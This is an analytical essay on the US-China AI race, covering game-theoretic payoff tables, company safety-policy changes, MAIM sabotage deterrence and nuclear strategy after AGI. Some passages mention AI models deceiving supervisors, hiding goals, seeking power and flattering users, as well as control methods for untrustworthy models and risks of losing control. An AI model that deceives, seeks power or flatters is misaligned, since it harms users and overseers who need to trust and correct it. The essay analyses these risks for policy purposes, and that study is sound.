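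Such responses are hard to speed up because legislatures take time to pass laws, and democracies make better laws after public debate. A race also encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about what it is debating. AI can help a little, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But using AI to draft a good treaty quickly doesn't give either government a reason to trust the other.

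However, more time doesn't guarantee that governments will respond. When Anthropic (2026) explained a change to its safety policy, it complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety despite three years of rapid AI progress, and that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This supports the claim that politics is slow, but it also suggests that slower AI development would help only if governments used the time.

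Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that racing also undermines technical safety research. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the capability of a developer's systems with the highest level of capability the developer can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the systems stay below that limit. The developer uses risk evaluation to determine how close it is to the limit. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop or slow down before crossing it "capability restraint."

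Suppose a laboratory tests a new model and finds that it deceives its supervisors. The test may prevent a disaster if the laboratory can delay the model, but it achieves much less if managers release the model anyway because a competitor is about to overtake them. Tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of progress make up a lot of safety research, and they too help much less if developers don't act on the results. Methods of controlling an untrustworthy model have a similar weakness, because most researchers expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability, and someone has to be able to stop development at that level.

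This research has some use even without the power to stop. A laboratory that can't accept a delay might still retrain the model, restrict who uses it or warn others. But the research loses much of its value when developers race, which is a problem for proponents who expect technical research to make a race safe.

Their other, simpler argument about research is that racing leaves researchers less time to make progress on safety before AI reaches each new level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. If there were five more generations before AGI, and each normally lasted a year, researchers would have five years to work before it arrived. At double speed, they would have two and a half.

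This answers the claim that slowing AI also slows safety research by the same amount. Frontier models do help safety researchers, but a slower pace gives them more time with each model. A racing country could try to make up for the lost time by putting more than twice as many people and chips on safety, but competition discourages this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note reports that OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. They also admit that nobody knows how much work alignment will take. If it is easy, half the time may be enough.

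### Does restraint pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in four payoff tables, with numbers that change as the argument proceeds. These are the values for one country. The bottom row isn't in their paper and comes from the calculation below.

| What happens | The case for racing | With the extra risks of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
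| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if it cuts the rival's chance of racing from 90% to below | 27% | 57% | 60% | 76% |

The numbers under "The case for racing" form a prisoner's dilemma. The extra risks lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, and doubts about whether the winner could dominate then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, after these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

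This is true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore what game theorists call weakly dominant, meaning that it never leaves the country worse off and sometimes leaves it better off. A government that accepted these numbers and assumed that it couldn't influence its rival would race.

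So the argument depends on how each country influences the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, because it convinces the rival that restraint means defeat. They didn't think the United States and China were in a race to AGI when they wrote, so they saw a danger of starting one.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if a country holds back, and *q* the chance that the rival races if the country races. With the numbers in the "doubts" column, holding back is worth 3(1 − p). Racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, which is 3 − 2q. Holding back is better when

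p < ⅔q.

If China is 90% likely to race when the United States does, q is 0.9 and racing is worth 1.2 to the United States. Holding back is worth 1.5 if it would cut the chance of a Chinese race to 50%, but only 0.9 if it would cut it to 70%. Holding back is therefore better only if p is below 0.6. With these payoffs, American restraint has to make a Chinese race at least a third less likely, whatever the value of q. If China would make the same choice regardless of what the United States did, p equals q and racing is better.

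The same method shows that even a prisoner's dilemma needn't lead to a race. With the payoffs that proponents of racing prefer, restraint is still the better choice for the United States if it cuts the chance that China races from 90% to below 27%. That would be a large drop, but the usual argument for racing assumes that neither country's choice affects the other's, although governments watch each other and respond.

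In their final table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which creates a trust dilemma like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. Holding back is then better when p is below 0.4 + 0.4q, so if q is 90%, p must be below 76%. It can still be better if it has no influence on the rival, as long as the rival's chance of racing is below two thirds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value to 5 because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would reduce the risks of AI. But two countries that happened not to race, with no inspections and no joint safety work, would get closer to 3. Because the 5 assumes a working agreement, the final table can't show that a country benefits from restraint before there is one. They ask readers to rely only on the order of the outcomes, which shows what kind of game the countries are playing but not how much influence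 restraint would need.

### If a mutual race is worse than losing

In all four tables, a mutual race ranks above losing to a rival who races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that this may be wrong, because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. They set that possibility aside, though it would completely change the result.

Suppose a mutual race is worth −1 and the other values in the "doubts" column stay the same. If the rival holds back, both choices still give 3. If the rival races, holding back gives 0 and racing gives −1. Restraint now never does worse than racing, whether or not it influences Beijing.

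Whether −1 is reasonable depends, as in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, on how much danger the second racer adds. The United States would add little risk by joining if a Chinese project racing alone already carried nearly all of it, but could add a lot if a close contest made both sides skimp on safety.

A country may still have reason to race even when a mutual race would be terrible. If racing alone is worth 4, as proponents claim, and a mutual race is worth −1, the two countries are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government that expected its rival to back down would gain by racing first and making sure the rival knew it, so fear of catastrophe would encourage threats as well as caution.

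Roussel and colleagues, whose group includes Dung, calculated in 2026 how bad a loss of control must be before a state should pause work on superintelligence. They value a safe victory at 1 and assume that a racing state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a pausing state runs none. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give these results:

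| How bad a loss of control is, compared with how good a safe victory is | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Race, even if the rival pauses |
| Between 1.6 and about 9 times | Pause if it expects the rival to pause |
| More than about 9 times | Pause, even if the rival races |

A leader who thinks of loss of control as a very bad industrial accident might not reach 1.6, while one who thinks of it as extinction could easily go above 9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that rushing will win it the race.

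The model also includes a case that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. A state that is far ahead pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. This complicates the healthy-lead argument, since the leader's pause gives the other state that chance.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are growing more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence includes Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and Biden's executive order of the same year. The order is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because Trump revoked it in January 2025.

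### What competition has done to company promises

Much of this argument assumes that developers take fewer precautions when they race. Two leading American companies have since added provisions about competition to their own safety policies.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" dangerous capability, such as one that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

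According to Fortune (2025), critics objected to this clause. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The four conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause departs from the 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Under the new framework, a rival's carelessness could give OpenAI grounds to lower its own safeguards, though the clause isn't evidence that the company has already done so.

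In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment, made in 2023, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

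Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. In a statement to *Business Insider*, reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, show that the change was smaller than it looked. The pledge had always had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same level of danger. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about more capable models. One was a promise of security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing model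 weights, which is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Aschenbrenner had considered such security the most urgent need.

Williams and Freund also report the defence that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that honesty about this was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Still, they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their own policies in response.

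The new policy also contains a written version of the healthy-lead argument. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it hasn't yet matched them. It makes no such promise for a close race in which some competitors lack strong safeguards, where a pause might matter most.

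### China or the company next door

OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's explanation of its new policy refer to "another frontier AI developer" and "other AI companies", without mentioning China. Those phrases could include DeepSeek or Alibaba, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's closest competitors were American companies seeking the same customers, investors and researchers. Domestic rivalry is the simplest explanation for both changes.

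China may have influenced Anthropic's decision indirectly. Besides competition, Anthropic gave two reasons for abandoning its old approach. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the political climate was hostile to regulation. Fear of China helped create that climate, because companies and officials had spent two years using it to argue against safety laws, one of which could have bound all the American laboratories at once. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

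If American companies mainly fear one another, Congress could relieve much of the pressure on them by law, without an agreement with Beijing. Proponents of racing would answer, as opponents of California's SB 1047 did, that such a law would help China catch up. Even so, the two policies are poor evidence that a race with China has forced American companies to be less careful.

### How large is the risk?

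Most of these calculations depend on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys. In one of them, a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Typical estimates for extinction alone were around 5%. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

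These figures measure opinion, come from different questions, and predate the agents of 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The political scientist James Fearon, a sceptic, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take him to be giving a reason to discount the threat, and reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their reply shows that a danger can be real before anyone understands it, but it doesn't help to estimate how likely this one is, so Fearon's question is a fair challenge to anyone who offers a precise percentage.

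People who agree about the risk from China can still reach different conclusions about racing if they disagree about the risk of losing control. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. An official who puts the chance of losing control of an American system at 5% should go ahead, while one who puts it at 30% should wait, although waiting leaves the 20% risk from China. Deterrence and agreements are both attempts to reduce that remaining risk.

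## March 2025 onward: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to giving its owner sole control of superintelligence. Such threats can reduce the danger from a rival's project, because a government that expects its bid for dominance to fail has less reason to make one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang's advertisement had earlier urged Trump to win the AI war, whereas this plan was meant to prevent any country from winning it.

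### Against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner about how much power superintelligence would give a state that alone had it, and compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they think an American crash programme to build it would be self-defeating because so much power is at stake. A programme like the one the US-China Commission had recommended would work only if China and Russia accepted American domination, or the risk that the Americans would lose control of their system and endanger everyone. Like Katzke and Futerman, they doubt that such a project could stay secret. Soviet spies found out about the original Manhattan Project, but no enemy could attack it.

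*The Manhattan Trap* counts a rival's temptation to attack among the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack as a deterrent. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect its victim to destroy it in return. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so none attempts one. They believe that something like MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt, and that governments should make it more stable.

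They expect a worried state to respond in steps, which they call an escalation ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** The state slows or spoils the project without revealing itself.
3. **Open cyberattack.** The state disrupts the project in a way that the rival will notice.
4. **Physical strikes on data centres.** Hendrycks and colleagues treat these as a last resort.
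5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the rival a warning and a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. Ordinary AI services would continue. To lower the risk of a mistake, they suggest that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from one that serves customers.

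In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already written in *TIME* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted the threat to enforce an international moratorium, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty.

Two other policies accompany deterrence. The first is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, laboratories would protect their model weights, and companies would build in safeguards against misuse. The second is competitiveness. The United States would make more chips at home to reduce its dependence on factories in Taiwan, use AI in its economy and armed forces, and write laws for AI agents. It would therefore keep competing with China in most of what people call the AI race.

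Nonproliferation partly conflicts with deterrence, because security good enough to keep criminals out of a laboratory also hinders the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Oscar Delaney (2025) concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, a level Aschenbrenner had advised them to reach.

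### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be before a nuclear first strike was worth trying:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. Suppose D is 100 and I is negligible. If π is 50%, a strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than 100. If π is 10%, victory must be worth more than 900. Submarines and mobile launchers keep π low, so a first strike makes no sense.

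The same analysis assumes that a state in control of AGI would dominate its rivals completely, which would leave nobody able to strike back. A threat against such a state has to work before its project succeeds. This makes MAIM less like mutual assured destruction than like attempts to stop a country from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and object to judging MAIM by how well it matches the Cold War. That is fair, but any form of deterrence must meet certain conditions, and four of them are harder to meet here:

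| What deterrence needs | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can see the danger | Radar and satellites detect missile launches | A dangerous project may look like an ordinary data centre |
| Both sides know the red line | A nuclear attack | Fully autonomous AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| The response works in time | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Sabotage must stop the project before it is finished |
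| The other side believes the threat | Both sides have spent decades preparing to retaliate | An attack on a data centre would break with normal practice |

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show how good its software is. Jason Ross Arnold makes this the central objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them, and better algorithms were a large part of its success. Watching a rival more closely creates another problem, because a spy who can see how near a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the method.

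Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too big and hot to hide easily underground. This is a good reason to think rivals could find the chips, but a weaker reason to think they could tell what the chips are being used for. From outside the building, thousands of AI systems doing research may look much like thousands answering customers' questions.

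Inspections would help, but David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the case for them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail and give the rival a reason to resist.

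The red line is also unclear. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, and developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be or how much they can improve it after training. A government could therefore move towards autonomous AI research in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI engineering already relies heavily on coding agents, so it is hard to say which further step would cross the line.

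A sharper definition might not fix this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which people in the field were divided over red lines for autonomous research. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One difficulty interviewees raised was that a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it is supposed to represent.

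Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, or through small acts of sabotage that signal displeasure. But a laboratory, unlike a country that brings down a power grid, could cross the line by accident, because it might discover only after training a new model that the model can do research unaided.

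### Stopping it in time, and being believed

Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that even a state that sees the danger can do anything about it. A government can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work to another site or spread it over many, so an attack may buy little time. Abecassis notes that developers can go back to an earlier version of a model if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but never stopped either.

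Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could do more than this, because the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years, and a country that tried to protect everything would have less money and time for research. Whether sabotage would work also depends on how quickly an intelligence recursion leads to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would leave time to intervene, while Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for anyone to respond.

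If sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published on March 13, that a threatened state might as well continue its project, since at worst it would lose what it would have given up by complying. To change this calculation, the threatening state would have to make sabotage almost certain to succeed or add some further punishment. MIRI's analysis reaches a similar conclusion and warns that punishment is far more likely to lead to war.

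Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that won't give up. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These benefits are real, but they would slow a race rather than prevent one.

The rival must also believe that the other country would carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND in early 2026, Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks could also provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China seems to have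 no long-range missile that the United States could be sure was not carrying a nuclear warhead. An American president would have to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear before it landed.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM. If both countries did this, neither could be confident of stopping the other.

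People now regard training a large model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as abnormal, but those attitudes might change. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. Each government would probably apply that reasoning only to its rival.

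Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that some leaders won't think this way. MAIM restrains a government only if it expects an attack, so a leader who has never taken the idea seriously could provoke one without meaning to. They also expect AI projects to become much better protected, perhaps with the help of AI that finds and fixes security flaws. If spying and cyberattacks, the comparatively safe steps on the ladder, stopped working, only missiles would be left.

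### A suspected hidden project

Suppose American intelligence learns that China has installed many advanced chips at a guarded site that uses far more electricity than its official purpose requires, and analysts think there is a 30% chance that the site is a secret attempt at an intelligence recursion. Arnold gives a similar example in which the chips turn out to be for a national cloud-computing service.

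Let the cost of allowing such a project to succeed be 100. A strike has a 50% chance of stopping it, and brings an expected cost of 20 from retaliation and escalation, whatever the site contains. In general, if *p* is the chance that the project is dangerous, *s* the chance that an attack stops it, *L* the loss if it succeeds and *E* the expected cost of escalation, attacking is better than doing nothing when

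p > E / (s × L).

With these numbers the threshold is 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40%, so the United States should not strike on a 30% suspicion. A quieter form of sabotage might have only a 20% chance of success but an expected escalation cost of 5. Its threshold would be 25%, so the president might approve it on the same 30% suspicion. This is one reason to expect a lot of covert sabotage long before any missile strike.

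The president can also wait. Suppose another month of spying would reveal what the site is for, but the project might succeed in the meantime. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, first counting a Chinese success as a loss of 100, then as 200 for officials who think it would be twice as bad.

| Choice | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 60 |
| Strike now | 35 | 50 |
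| Spy for a month, with a 20% chance of being too late | 23 | 41 |
| Spy for a month, with an 80% chance of being too late | 28 | 55 |

Waiting for better intelligence is the best choice in three of the four cases. In the fourth, officials believe that the loss would be enormous and could come within weeks, and their best choice is to strike at once, despite a 70% chance that the site is harmless. The evidence about the site is the same in all four cases, so the difference comes entirely from officials' beliefs about superintelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with a different scenario and a similar result. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

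Chinese leaders have to guess what Washington is thinking. If they expect a strike, they may hurry to finish, disperse the chips or attack first, even if the site really is a cloud service. Arnold describes how each side's fear of being attacked could push both to attack first. Covert sabotage could make matters worse if China discovered it and took it for the start of a larger attack.

China could end the crisis by letting inspectors in, and this is the strongest argument for the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. A refusal would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the site might contain military or commercial secrets unrelated to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. That argument is partly right, because an American president could face this choice even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that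 adopted MAIM would also have prepared the attack in advance, and China would know it.

### What a delay would be worth

MAIM works best while the most advanced AI needs huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that to change. Sabotage can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and progress in dispersed computing may let a country train a model across many small sites. One reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training costs fell threefold each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $4 million five years later. Almost any government could hide a project that small. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better ways of checking on one another.

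A long standoff might also make AI more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side, watched its rivals and pushed back against them. Training an AI to prevail over a powerful adversary could encourage it to seek power, which is what alignment researchers most want to avoid. But states would want loyal AI in any case, and a slower pace would give researchers longer to work on alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk of misaligned AI, or whether it is more likely than a race to end in nuclear war. They still think deterrence deserves further study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent.

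In December 2025 Delaney roughly estimated how likely MAIM was to occur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM depends on several uncertain steps, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as more or less the default.

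To judge whether a delay would be worth the danger, Delaney suggests comparing the chance of solving alignment, the value of a future shared with China and the harm of a nuclear war. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 1 if the United States dominates it and 0.8 if it shares power with China, while a nuclear war or a failure of alignment is worth 0. A race with a 50% chance of solving alignment is then worth 0.5. If MAIM buys enough time to raise that chance to 70%, it is worth 0.56 before counting any risk of war. If the race carries no risk of nuclear war, MAIM is better only if its own risk is below about 11%. If the race carries a 10% risk, MAIM could carry almost 20% and still be better.

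In 2026 RAND researchers proposed ways to keep the peace without threatening sabotage. Under Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep up its own, and disperse and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly proposes that the United States should be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it.

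These plans are close to the opposite of MAIM, which requires each country to leave its AI projects visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one side absolute power. If he is right, threatening attacks creates a danger for little benefit. But if a single step could give one side that power, both countries could have hidden and fortified their projects just when each most needed to know what the other was doing. Better protection for American data centres also wouldn't make a Chinese laboratory more careful, so resilience does less than deterrence could to prevent loss of control.

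On this evidence, MAIM is more likely to delay a race than to replace it. Each country would still gain by reaching superintelligence unseen, so some of the competition would move into better algorithms and hidden sites. MAIM would also create another way for war to start, because governments would have to prepare attacks that they might have to order on poor information. Inspections could make such a war much less likely, but a country that allows foreign inspectors into its most advanced laboratories has already accepted much of what an agreement to slow down would require. Abecassis would draw the line well before autonomous research, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. Such a line would be easier to monitor and would leave far more time to respond, but it would delay some of AI's benefits.

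## September 2025 to October 2026: would the winner dominate, and would a race bring war?

Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence makes sense only if the finished system would be intolerable. The case for racing rests on much the same assumption. In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors disagree about how much power AGI would bring and whether a fast race makes war more likely.

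### Would speed bring clarity?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer. She thinks great powers get into crises mostly by misreading each other, and that this risk is greatest before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got or what it would fight over. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led Washington and Moscow into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner, she argues, would leave less time for such mistakes.

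AGI might then help to prevent crises. Kreps describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", a forecasting tool that governments could use to test a blockade or a sanction before imposing it. If rival governments used the same assumptions in their simulations, they might at least agree on how a move would look to the other side.

Her argument assumes that each government can see roughly how the other is doing, for example from published test results and the size of training clusters. She concedes that a state counting on a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy, and that a more open rival could then lose out.

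Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed of AI progress is the problem. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He assumes that AI will improve very fast, that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably, and that being first brings an advantage, and he argues that developers will cut corners in those conditions.

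Brundage's evidence is that AI companies once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 their safety reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, he argues, companies would also be fixing more of the faults they could easily find. Instead, they kept releasing models with obvious faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users too much.

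Kreps and Brundage disagree most directly about whether a race can be both fast and open. Competition gives each side a reason to hide its best methods, so a race may bring the speed Kreps wants without the transparency. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so even a much faster race would leave a long period of ambiguity. If the wait were 20 years and each year carried a 1% chance of war through misunderstanding, the total risk would be about 18%. If racing halved the wait but doubled the yearly risk, the total would be about the same.

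The forecasting tool is doubtful too. James Fearon argues in his essay for the same collection that AGI won't be able to predict events such as a war between the United States and China, because they depend on too many hidden interactions. There is also no real test data, so a president couldn't tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Kreps is more persuasive about secrecy. But publishing test results and computing capacity would reduce misjudgements however fast AI is developed, so her argument supports openness more than racing.

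### Nuclear weapons after AGI

Fearon doubts that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear power.

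To change this, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or stop every one from arriving. Destroying them all would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hitting them at the same moment. A strike on 100 targets with an independent 99% chance of destroying each would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders wouldn't know the true odds.

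The defender could also make the task harder. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air and choose its movements at random so that no computer could predict them. If AI could find submarines in the ocean, a country could move its missile submarines into a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

A cyberattack on the command network might avoid this problem by disabling every weapon at once. Fearon replies that militaries already isolate much of this equipment from outside networks and could isolate it further. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

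He considers a perfect defence even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight, and bombs can be delivered without them. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

These countermeasures make Fearon's conclusion plausible, but deterrence could survive AGI and still become more dangerous. He mentions missiles that need no contact after launch, which would protect them from hacking but could also make them impossible to recall. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities could cause a war if anyone found them. An intelligence explosion might also leave little time to put countermeasures in place.

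Someone could always reply that a superintelligence would find a way round every countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, including controlling the minds of generals, discussing defences would be pointless. Racing for it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

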